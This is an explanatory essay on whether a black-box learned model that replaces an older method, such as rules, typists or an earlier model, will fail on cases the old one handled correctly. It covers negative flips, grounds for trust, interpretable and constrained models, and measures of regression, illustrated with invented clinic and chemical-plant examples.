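# Trusting a black-box model in place of an older method: will it make errors the old one did not?

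## Why a better model can still make new errors

A learned model is a computer program that developers fit to examples instead of writing out its rules. Organisations now use such models to replace many older methods, including written rules, physical formulas, lookup tables, the judgement of trained staff and earlier learned models. The usual argument for the switch is that the new model makes fewer errors than the old method on some set of test cases.

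The operator, the person or organisation that acts on the output and is responsible for the result, still needs to know whether the new model will fail on cases that the old method got right. A score cannot answer this, because it gives the number of errors but does not show which cases they occur on. Examining the model rarely answers it either, because many learned models are black boxes. People can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot tell from a model's workings why it produced a particular output.

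### Written methods and learned models

A conventional program starts from a specification of what it should do. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around learned models, gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. Its specification determines the right answer for every valid date, so a reviewer can check the code against it. A single wrong date counts as a bug, even if the function is right 99 percent of the time and the team never fixes it. When a user reports a wrong answer, a developer can run that date through the code one step at a time, find the faulty line (a mistake in the leap-year rule, say), correct it without changing the rest of the code, and run the tests again.

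Physical models can be inspected in much the same way, and their limits often follow from what they leave out. Kästner points out that Newton's laws of motion give wrong answers at very high speeds, at very small scales and in very strong gravity. Physicists know these limits beforehand, so an engineer can check whether a job falls within them.

Developers build a learned model differently, starting with examples that pair an input with the answer they want, such as a scan with a confirmed diagnosis. They choose a mathematical form with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights little by little so that the outputs come closer, on average, to the wanted answers. In a passage that Willison reproduces on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the dataset to source code and training to the compiler that turns source code into a working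 program. A person can read the dataset and the outline of the network, but the model's behaviour depends on the weights, and reading those gives almost no idea of how the model will treat a particular case.

Developers accept that some of a model's outputs will be wrong because they use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify. It is easy to ask for the text spoken in a recording, for example, but nobody can write a complete set of rules for producing it. Kästner argues that the word "bug" fits such a model badly. Its developers ask whether it is good enough for the purpose. A programmer works deductively from a general rule to the particular case, while training works inductively from particular cases towards something like a rule. A strong pattern in the examples does not guarantee that the rule holds beyond them.

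Repairing a learned model is also different, because its wrong outputs don't come from a faulty line of code. Developers can add examples of the failure and retrain the model, but retraining can change any of the weights, so fixing one error may introduce another. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) observed in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that retrained models get some examples wrong that they used to get right, even when the task has not changed.

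Ordinary training does nothing to stop a new model from failing on cases the old method got right, which is probably the plainest reason new errors appear. The training algorithm tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the wanted answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, note that the usual loss depends only on the right answer and the model's confidence in it, so it takes no account of what an earlier version did. Two new models can therefore have exactly the same loss even if one keeps all the old successes and the other gives up some of them for an equal number of new ones. If the old method was a rule set or a physical formula, the problem is worse, because the training algorithm normally has no access to that method at all.

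### How people come to know a method's weak spots

Users can learn the limits of a written method by reading it. They can also learn a method's limits by using it for long enough, even if it is a black box. In an invented example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor uses a model that predicts which discharged patients will soon return to hospital, and she learns over a year that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is more accurate overall but errs on elderly patients. Unaware of this, she keeps trusting it for them and makes wrong decisions that she would not have made with the old model.

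The authors generalize from the example and call an update compatible with a user's understanding of the system if, on every input where the user trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is also right. The condition about trust matters because a new error does less harm when the doctor checks the prediction anyway.

Other software can depend on a method's behavior in the same way, so a more accurate replacement can make the whole system work worse. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that reads receipts with a character-recognition model and checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. The staff compiled the list while using the old model, which could tell a zero from a letter. After engineers retrain the model on a larger and messier collection of handwriting, it reads more text correctly overall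 but tends to read zeros as the letter O. The fake name comes out as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the receipt passes.

In both examples the old method was also a learned model, presumably as hard to read as its successor. The update took away the benefit of the users' experience with the old model. An operator who replaces a readable rule set with a black box loses that benefit too, along with the ability to read how the method reaches its answers.

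### Conventional methods fail as well

Older methods make errors too. *Model error* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that ordinary software is just as exposed to this problem, because programmers always build it on an incomplete picture of the world. The code may match its specification perfectly, but the specification may omit a situation that later occurs. In the introduction to his book, Kästner notes that software without machine learning has delivered radiation overdoses and crashed planes. He adds that full, formal specifications are rare. Engineers mostly work from vague ones and fill the gaps through testing and conversation.

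Written methods do not always stay readable either. Global climate models, which are based on physics, often have more than a million lines of code and inevitably contain mistakes, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. A rule set can also become hard to follow after twenty years of added exceptions. Each rule makes sense alone, but working out which one will decide a given case can require a specialist who may have retired.

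The difference in opacity between an older method and a black-box model is partly one of degree. Even in a complicated rule set, a person with patience can trace a wrong output back to the rules that produced it, which is seldom possible with a large neural network. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk management framework from the US standards institute, lists among the added risks of AI greater opacity, failures that are harder to predict in large pre-trained models, and difficulty in deciding what to test. An older method also makes errors, but its users have had time to find many of them and adjust their work accordingly, whereas a replacement starts without that history.

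### What a test score measures

Developers usually split their labelled examples before training. They train the model on one part, the training set, and test it on another, the test set, which the model has not seen. The held-out accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right. The sets must be separate because a model can reproduce the answers to its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

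Held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of performance in use only if the live cases resemble the test cases. A change in the mix of cases is called distribution shift. A cancer model trained and tested on scans from one hospital may do much worse at another, where the patients and equipment differ. The same can happen over time, since data that described the work well three years ago may no longer do so.

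A physical formula or a rule that captures a real cause often keeps working when the mix of cases changes. A learned model may instead rely on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Kästner retells what he calls an urban legend about a network trained to recognise tanks in photographs. All the tank pictures were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy ones, so the network learned only to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The test pictures came from the same collection, so this shortcut raised the test score. But the network would miss a tank on a cloudy day, an error that a human observer would easily avoid.

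Kästner does not condemn every shortcut. Some models learned to use the scanner's number, because hospitals use mobile scanners for very sick patients. If doctors keep choosing scanners this way, and nobody wants the model to replace their judgement, the number may be legitimate evidence. The shortcut becomes a hazard when the link between scanner and illness exists only in the collected data.

Even if the data do not shift, a single accuracy figure gives every case the same weight. A model that misses every case of a rare cancer loses almost nothing on its score if the test set contains few or no patients with that cancer, even though an old rule written specifically for it would have caught those cases.

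### Four outcomes for one case

A more useful comparison puts the same case to both methods and records whether each was right. There are four possible results.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method right** | Both right | Negative flip |
| **Old method wrong** | Positive flip | Both wrong |

The vocabulary of flips comes from research on updating one learned model to another; Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define all four outcomes for image classifiers. Nothing in the definitions requires the old method to be a learned model, and they work equally well for a rule set or a clerk. Negative flips are the cases an operator loses by switching. Engineers also call such a loss a regression, a term from the software industry for something that worked before an update and fails after it. (The statistical technique called regression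 is unrelated.)

The table makes the trouble with scores easy to see. If N is the number of cases, then

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / N.

Comparing two accuracy scores gives the difference between the number of positive flips (old errors corrected) and negative flips (new errors made), but not how many there are of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new model gets 60 wrong. If all 60 were among the old 100, the new model has corrected 40 errors and made no new ones. If none were, it has corrected all 100 old errors and made 60 new ones. Accuracy rises by four percentage points either way, and anything between these extremes is possible. Even two networks with equal accuracy typically err on different cases.

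For the same reason, Yan and colleagues treat the error rate and the rate of negative flips as separate goals. A developer can eliminate negative flips by copying the old model, but that improves nothing. Lowering the error rate is certain to eliminate them only if the error rate reaches zero. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) applies the same definition to large language models, whose successive versions can also lose right answers while the overall score improves.

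The cases that the old method got right and the new model gets wrong may not all be borderline, so the new model won't necessarily show low confidence on them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases these errors, called negative flips, also occur on examples where confidence is high, for instance because of spurious correlations.

Sorting cases into the four outcomes requires knowing the right answer to each case, which is often expensive and sometimes impossible. Counting flips also gives each one the same weight, however serious its effect. Kästner remarks that users of a voice assistant may forgive a mistake in adding asafetida to a shopping list but will not forgive one in handling "Call mom". A hundred positive flips on requests like the first may not make up for one negative flip on a request like the second.

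### A lost case and a new kind of error

A negative flip is a single case that the old method got right and the new one gets wrong, but the kind of error may be familiar. Suppose a clinic replaces its typists with a speech-recognition model, and the model sometimes mishears drug names, as the typists did. If it mishears a name that a typist would have heard correctly, that is a negative flip. But the clinic already knows that drug names can be misheard, and a pharmacist probably checks for such errors.

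Suppose that during a pause in the recording, the model writes a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. The typists left gaps and made slips, but they did not invent sentences. The clinic has no check for this new kind of error because it has not needed one before.

A replacement can produce many negative flips (cases the old method got right and the new one gets wrong) that are all familiar types of error, and it can also make a new type of error without any negative flip. For example, a typist might leave a gap at a noisy stretch of a recording where a careful listener could have made out the words. If the model fills that stretch with an invented sentence, both methods were wrong, and the case is counted in the "both wrong" cell. But a doctor who reads the transcript would notice a gap and could ask the colleague who made the recording, whereas a smooth false sentence would give the doctor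 no reason to ask.

Negative flips and new kinds of error also have to be found in different ways. Anyone with labelled cases and the outputs of both methods can count negative flips mechanically. But someone has to notice a new kind of error before anyone can count it, and the test may not reveal it. If the clinic scores transcripts by the share of words that are right, an invented sentence just adds a few wrong words to the total, as a few misheard words would.

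## What trust means here and what it can rest on

A clinic that replaces its typists with a speech-recognition model has to act on the new transcripts before anyone knows all the ways the model can fail. People would call this trusting the model, but "trust" can mean a state of mind or a way of acting, and it leaves open what the clinic trusts the model to do.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trusting a device means expecting it to help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose something, while relying on it means letting it do the job. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an operator may trust a device and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long, and a doctor with forty letters to sign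 may doubt a model and still sign its transcripts without reading them.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Lee and See call this misuse. They call relying too little disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

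To avoid both, people's trust in each function of a device has to match what that function can do. Lee and See call this functional specificity. The doctor in the readmission example had this kind of trust, since she had learned to rely on the model for elderly patients in particular. The update made her trust misplaced, though she had changed nothing. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a passage in which the psychologist Robert Hoffman describes the same effect with his word processor. He is sure of it for simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones, but after every upgrade he becomes unsure about many of its functions.

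Some philosophers use "reliance" in another sense, for our attitude to a stool we expect to hold our weight, and keep "trust" for cases where we could feel betrayed. They disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine at all. Durán and a co-author have surveyed this debate, but an operator's decision doesn't depend on its outcome.

### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting an AI model always means trusting that it will keep some contract, a description of what the model is supposed to do. They insist on making the contract explicit. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

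They give the example of a user who trusts a model because its screens look professional. Good screens and good models often come from the same large budget, so the user may well be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the screens and the user's trust would stay the same, so the trust was unwarranted all along. Their proposed test is to measure people's trust, make the model worse or better, and measure their trust again.

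Trust carried over from an old method would often fail this test. Suppose the transcripts arrive on the same form and in the same tray as before. The doctors keep trusting them because the typists were good, and for a while they would trust a bad model just as much. If the model happens to be good, their trust does no harm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases by distinguishing appropriate trust, which matches the system's actual abilities, from warranted trust, which is caused by those abilities.

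Jacovi and colleagues also ask what it means to trust that a model is correct. They imagine two models that each get half their cases right. One errs at random, while the other errs in a pattern the user knows, so she can tell which cases to give it. She has more reason to trust the second model's answers on those cases. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in correctness depends on being able to tell which cases a model gets right. By this measure, users have less basis for trusting a replacement than the old method, even if the replacement is more accurate, until they have learned its pattern of errors.

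### Four claims an operator might want to trust

"The new model is better" can stand for at least four different contracts.

| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Better on average | The new model makes fewer errors in total than the old method. |
| No group worse off | In every listed group of cases and every listed operating condition, the new error rate is no higher than the old one. |
| Few lost cases | The new model gets wrong at most a stated share of the cases that the old method got right. |
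| No new kind of severe error | The new model makes no severe error of a type that the old method did not make. |

The table runs roughly from the weakest assurance to the strongest, but the order isn't strict. A model can lose very few cases and still be worse for a small group if all the losses fall there. A model with no new kind of error may make more of the old kind. An operator may well need to hold a model to several of these contracts at once.

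The claim about lost cases is about negative flips as a share of the cases the old method got right, whereas the negative flip rate is their share of all cases tested. If the old method was right 92 percent of the time, losing 0.5 percent of its correct cases gives a negative flip rate of 0.46 percent.

A hypothetical test at the clinic shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. The clinic has 10,000 recordings, 6,000 from quiet consulting rooms and 4,000 from noisy wards. The typists made errors in 300 of the consulting-room transcripts and 500 of the ward transcripts. The model made errors in 200 and 300, so it was better on average and in both conditions. Of the 9,200 recordings the typists got right, the model got 46 wrong, or 0.5 percent, which is within the clinic's limit of 1 percent. The model therefore passes on the first three rows of the table. In 43 of those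 46 cases it misheard a word. In the other three it wrote that the patient takes a drug that nobody had mentioned.

The average counts each of these three transcripts as one error among 500. Comparing groups still averages within each group, so it also hides a rare error spread over both conditions. The comparison also covers only the groups that someone thought to list. If the model invents text when a speaker pauses, the clinic would need a category for recordings with a long pause, and it has none. The limit on lost cases restricts how many correct transcripts the model may spoil but not how badly, and it leaves out every recording that the typists also got wrong.

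A test that finds no invented drugs would not show that the model never invents them, either. If the model invents a drug in one of every 20,000 recordings on average, the chance that the clinic finds no such case in a test of 10,000 recordings is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61 percent.

The claim about new severe errors depends on someone deciding what counts as a kind of error. If the clinic only marks transcripts right or wrong, no replacement can make a new kind of error, but if it sorts errors finely enough, almost every error is new. The contract therefore has to list the types of error that the clinic considers severe and record which of them the old method made. Drawing up that list takes judgement about the work the transcripts are for and can't be done by calculation from the test results.

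*Trust in AI* (2022) describes the operator's problem in a way that fits all four contracts. The operator uses the available evidence about a model's behaviour to estimate how likely it is to keep a given contract. The operator then considers that estimate and the consequences of failure to decide how much of the work a person should still do. On this view, a clinic might let the model's routine letters go out unread but still have a person check every drug name.

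### A tested record as the ground for trust

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust in automation into three kinds: what the device has done (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). Most of the dispute over black boxes is about whether performance is enough when the process is unknown.

Medicine offers the best case for trusting a method without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both, because patients got better. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers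 expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. Requiring doctors to understand a treatment before using it would have ruled out lithium and might still have allowed the mastectomies.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give this position a philosophical basis. They argue that although a computer simulation has too many steps for any person to check, a researcher is justified in believing its result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The idea goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made the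 first one by luck.

Durán and Formanek look for evidence of that reliability outside the simulation, because a researcher can't establish it by looking inside. One source is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation compares its results with measurements. Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures and check whether their results agree. The remaining sources are the history of earlier successes and failures with such methods and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself. Durán has since extended the account to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI.

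Some of the grounds for trusting simulations are weaker for learned models. Verification needs a specification to check the program against, and a learned model has none for the task itself. Trust then has to depend more on validation. The old method also tends to have an advantage because it has a history of successes and failures.

For an operator who fears new severe errors, the main problem with a record is that it shows only that the model is right most of the time. A model that is right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 is reliable by this standard even if the remaining case kills someone. A record also covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Jacovi and colleagues similarly describe trust based on behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation. Such trust is only as good as the assumptions that the test data are accurate and representative, that conditions will not shift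 much, and that the measure reflects the contract. For example, a clinic that scores its transcripts by the share of correct words has a record of word accuracy, but not of whether the model meets the contract "never invents a drug".

Defenders of the record can reply that the clinic should test that contract. Testers control what goes into a test set, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, so they can build one to check for a particular error they fear. The clinic could play the model a thousand recordings of silence, coughing and rustling paper and count the sentences it writes. It could also use the model only on the kinds of recording it has tested and keep checking samples after the switch. This is a good reply for errors that someone has already imagined, but it is weaker for the others, and new kinds of error are often ones that nobody imagined.

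### A model that people can understand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that operators should avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of black boxes for serious decisions. Developers still fit these models to data, but in a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms.

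Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a learned model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts about as well. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. Different algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Performance improved more when the researchers could read the model, notice false assumptions and errors in the data, and correct them.

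These examples show how a black-box model can introduce new errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has at least one mistake about 73 percent of the time. A rule with two inputs largely avoids this risk. COMPAS also doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge working without COMPAS would have considered the seriousness as a matter of course. With a readable model, she could see that it was missing and allow for it.

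Rudin also mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) presumably describes the same episode, in which Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's black-box model during the California wildfires of 2018. The old index was a published formula that anyone could check. Its replacement seems to have understated the danger when people most needed an accurate reading.

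Unlike a track record, an understanding of how a model works can reveal an error before it happens. Models trained on hospital records have ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have sent away patients who needed that care. A doctor who can read "asthma lowers risk" in the model will object at once, whereas on an accuracy test using the same records, the model would have scored better for including it.

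Against this, *Trust in AI* argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Behaviour alone can be evidence that a model will keep a contract, and a person may follow every step of a model without knowing whether the steps are sound. Jacovi and colleagues agree that interpretability isn't sufficient. They say that seeing how a model reasons supports trust only if the user understands the real process and it matches what she already knows about good reasoning in the field. A patient who doesn't know the field gains very little from being shown a short decision tree for chemotherapy doses rather than a long one. Readable rules can also mislead people who do know the field, if they mistake a pattern in the data for a cause.

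The patient doesn't have to be the one who reads the model. An expert can examine it on everyone's behalf, as an engineer examines a bridge, although the patient is then trusting the expert. Rudin's evidence that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes comes mostly from tables of data in criminal justice, medicine, energy and finance, and she reports that she has not met a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Nobody has a three-rule model that turns speech into text, so the argument for readable models gives little help to the clinic, which must choose between a black box and the typists. A separate procedure can explain a black box's outputs afterwards, but Rudin considers such explanations unreliable.

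### A design that limits what the model can do

An operator can also leave the model opaque and restrict its outputs. Rudin counts some lightly constrained models as interpretable, such as one that developers force to give a higher output whenever a certain input rises. A lender could require that an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's score. The lender would not need to test for this, because the form of the model guarantees it for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data.

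If the old method gives a number, the operator can tie the new model to it. Suppose a physical formula predicts the level of a river, and engineers let a learned model correct the prediction by at most 20 centimetres either way. By simple arithmetic,

error of the corrected prediction ≤ error of the formula + 20 cm.

Where the formula was within 5 centimetres of the truth, the new system can't be off by more than 25. If only an error of half a metre or more would endanger anyone, the engineers have ruled out a severe error in every case where the formula was good, without knowing how the model works. They could not get that guarantee from any test record. Some designs for aircraft collision avoidance follow a similar principle, keeping an older method ready to take over from the network.

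A tight limit preserves the old method's mistakes. If the formula is wrong by a metre, the model can remove at most 20 centimetres of the error, even when its own estimate is right. Limits also exclude only the errors that designers anticipated, and a dose within the permitted range may still be wrong for the patient. A deeper objection is that developers use learned models for tasks they can't fully specify, so it is odd to expect them to specify the limits.

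Ruling out some bad outputs is usually much easier than describing the right one. For example, a simple detector can tell fairly well whether anyone is speaking, so the clinic could block all text from stretches where nobody is. This would deal with sentences invented during a pause, but not with false sentences invented while someone mumbles, because recognising those as false requires working out what the person said, which is the original task. Such checks are therefore a strong ground for trust when severe errors are easy to describe, and a weak one for free text, where they often aren't.

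Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and can be fragile when it rests on only one. The operator has another reason to combine grounds, because a record shows how often known errors occur, a limit can rule out some errors, and reading the model, where possible, can reveal an error nobody had listed.

### Does caution about new errors protect the old ones?

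These demands may seem unfair, because nobody had to show that the old method made no new kinds of severe error when it was introduced, and its errors hurt people every day. Suppose a hospital's current screening method misses 100 cancers a year, and a new model would miss 60, including 20 that the current method would have caught. If the hospital rejects the model because of those 20, it misses 40 more cancers a year than it would with the model. The doctors' familiarity with the old errors doesn't help those patients. Similarly, a bank that keeps a worse fraud detector to avoid unfamiliar errors loses more money to fraud.

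One answer is that the 60 patients the model saves are different people from the 20 it fails, and the gain to one group doesn't compensate the other. I think how much this matters depends on whether anyone could have predicted who would lose. If the 20 are scattered unpredictably, every patient had a better chance with the new model and would have reason to choose it. If they are all women with dense breast tissue, those women had a worse chance with the new model from the start, and the improved average gave them no reason to choose it. This is why we should want the claim that no group is worse off as well as the claim about averages.

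The other answer is that operators have no workarounds for errors they have never met. An error's harm depends on whether someone catches it, so a fair comparison would add up, for each kind of error,

number of errors × share that nobody catches × harm from each one.

The clinic's drug names give an example, again with invented numbers. The typists mishear 100 a year, the pharmacist catches 95, and 5 reach a patient. The model makes only 40 of these errors, and the pharmacist catches 38. But it also produces 10 made-up prescriptions that look normal, so the pharmacist has no reason to question any of them. Errors have fallen from 100 to 50, but the number that reach a patient has risen from 5 to 12.

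Staff can learn to work around the model's errors. If after some months the clinic has a check that catches 9 of the 10 invented prescriptions, only 3 errors reach a patient, fewer than under the typists. So the initial lack of workarounds is a reason to introduce the model gradually and look hard for new errors, but a poor reason to reject it permanently. Given the harm the old errors did, a demand for no new errors at all seems indefensible to me. It is much easier to defend a demand for no new errors that are both severe and hard to catch. Medical researchers deal with a related trade-off in non-inferiority trials, which accept a new treatment if it is worse than the old by no more than a stated margin.

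### A railway rule: at least as good overall

French law has settled some of these questions for trams and metros. Since a 2003 decree, new urban systems have had to meet a principle called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent"). The current version, in a 2017 decree, requires a new system, or a modified part of an existing one, to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and others as the existing system or comparable ones. The comparison must take account of improvements in engineering practice, so the standard rises over time.

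The official guide, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), interprets this more strictly than the claim about averages. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, does not let a project make up for a greater risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. It cites the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them. Within those limits, it accepts a weakness in one piece of equipment if another piece, or a special operating or maintenance measure, makes up for it.

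A new tram line draws people out of their cars, and since driving is more dangerous, even a tram with mediocre safety might save lives. In its guide, STRMTG refuses to count this benefit, arguing that doing so would steadily lower the safety of future systems. Someone who cares only about total deaths could fairly object that more people may die now as a result. The guide also doesn't let a project justify a new system by showing that it is as safe as an existing one with a poor safety record.

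A project team can show that it meets the principle by following recognised standards, comparing the new system with a reference system, or explicitly analysing the risks. Comparison saves the most work, because the team doesn't have to repeat safety arguments that engineers have already made. But the reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and it must do a comparable job under comparable conditions. The team must also justify its claim to have identified every difference between the two systems.

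That last condition would be harder to meet with a black box, though STRMTG did not write the guide for learned models. Engineers who replace one door mechanism with another can list the differences from the drawings. If they replaced a rule-based controller with a neural network, the drawings would show the new parts but not the situations in which the two controllers act differently. The guide requires an explicit risk analysis for innovations that have no reference system, and such a network would probably count as one. To use the comparison with a reference system at all, the engineers would have to run both controllers on the same situations and look for differences in what they do.

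## Comparing the two methods case by case

To find the cases that the old method gets right and the model gets wrong, an operator can run both methods on the same labelled cases and compare the answers one by one. Someone must have established the right answers without using either method. The cases should come from the work the model will do, and they must be cases that no one has used to train the model or tune the old rules.

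### Filling in the table

In this invented example, a chemical plant's sensors raise thousands of alarms, most of which need no action. For years, written rules have decided which alarms to send to the control room and which to dismiss. The plant is considering using a learned model instead. Its engineers collect 10,000 past alarms for which a later inspection settled whether anything was wrong. They run every alarm through both methods, in the versions and settings the plant would use, and record the right answer, the rules' answer and the model's answer.

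| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules right** | 8,800 | 200 | 9,000 |
| **Rules wrong** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The rules were right on 90 percent of the alarms and the model on 93 percent. With those scores, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 700 negative flips, and the table shows there were 200.

The engineers should also keep and read the list of those 200 alarms, since most of them may come from one pump. With the full record, they can fill in the same table for each type of alarm or each part of the plant. They can also reuse the cases later. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of high-value cases, taken from core work and earlier failures, that a team reruns whenever the model version, the prompt or the underlying documents change. A frozen set loses its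 value if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

### Measures of what the replacement loses

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate, the share of all cases tested that are negative flips. For the plant it is 200/10,000, or 2.0 percent. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language models and found negative flips throughout GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

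Other researchers use the same name but divide by the number of old successes, as the clinic did when it set its limit on lost cases. For the plant that gives 200/9,000, or 2.2 percent. The two versions are easy to convert:

share of all cases = share of old successes × accuracy of the old method.

The choice of denominator hardly matters at the plant, where the rules are right 90 percent of the time, but it matters a great deal when the old method was weak. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* reports a test of two versions of the language model Qwen on 3,000 hard exam questions. The old version got 1,245 right, and the new one got 365 of those wrong, which is 29.3 percent of the old successes but 12.2 percent of all questions. The gap was even wider for the model Mistral on a collection of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Although overall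 accuracy rose by 1.8 points, the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved, which is 55 percent of the old successes but about 5 percent of the collection.

Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of the old method's successes that the new model also gets right, so it equals one minus the flip rate on the second denominator. The plant's score is 8,800/9,000, or 97.8 percent. The score reaches 0 only if the new model fails on every case the old method got right, so their remark that it would be 0 if all the new model's errors were new isn't quite right. If all 700 of the model's errors had fallen on alarms the rules handled correctly, the plant's score would still be 8,300/9,000, or 92 percent.

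None of these figures accounts for the new model's accuracy. A model that makes few errors can't produce many negative flips, even if the old method got all of those cases right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate and calls the result the negative flip impact. At the plant it is 200/700, so the rules would have avoided 29 percent of the model's errors.

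Yan and colleagues correct for accuracy in another way, by asking how many flips there would be if the two methods erred independently. The rules are right with probability 0.90 and the model is wrong with probability 0.07, so independence would give 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.063, or 630 negative flips in 10,000 alarms. The relative flip rate is the observed rate divided by this expected one:

relative rate = 0.020 / (0.90 × 0.07) = 32 percent.

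The plant has far fewer flips than it would if the two methods' errors were independent, because both tend to fail on the same alarms. The model errs on half of the alarms that the rules got wrong and on only 2.2 percent of the others. A relative rate above 100 percent would be a bad sign, because it would mean that the model errs more often on alarms the rules got right than on those they got wrong.

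| Measure | Calculation | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate, all cases | 200 / 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Negative flip rate, old successes only | 200 / 9,000 | 2.2% |
| Compatibility score | 8,800 / 9,000 | 97.8% |
| Negative flip impact | 200 / 700 | 29% |
| Relative flip rate | 0.020 / 0.063 | 32% |

### How many cases real replacements lose

Negative flips appear even between models built the same way. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image-recognition networks trained on the same photographs, differing only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but on 10.4 percent of the images only one of them was right. Because their accuracies were equal, these images split evenly, so replacing either network with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2 percent of all images. If the networks had erred independently, the figure would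 have been 17 percent, so their relative rate was about 31 percent, similar to the plant's.

The same researchers compared many pairs of network designs, and every pair had some negative flips. In many cases the flip rate was of the same order as the gain in accuracy. AlexNet is an early and much weaker network than ResNet-152, yet it was right and ResNet-152 wrong on 3 percent of the images. Some training methods lower the rate.

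Judging by the twins, part of the plant's list of 200 alarms is probably an accident of one training run. If the developers retrained the model from different starting weights, it might lose a rather different 200. So the list isn't a permanent description of the model's weak spots, and the engineers need to repeat the comparison after every retraining.

More training data does not reliably help either. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, added labelled pictures to the training set in rounds and retrained the network each time. Accuracy kept rising. The negative flip rate between rounds fell on a collection with 10 classes of picture but rose on one with 100. In another test with 15 classes, the rate fell while the classes were balanced but rose when some became scarce. They suspect that a network fits itself too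 closely to its few examples of a rare class, so its answers on that class change from one round to the next. This gives operators a good reason to look at rare types of case separately.

Bansal and colleagues found larger losses when they trained one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. For predicting which patients would die in hospital, a simple statistical model ranked patients by risk better after the update, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning that it made errors on 60 percent of the cases that the earlier version got right. Over three tasks and two kinds of model, the average scores ran from 0.40 to 0.76. An operator replacing a long-established method would hope for higher scores, since a model trained on 200 examples gets many cases right by luck.

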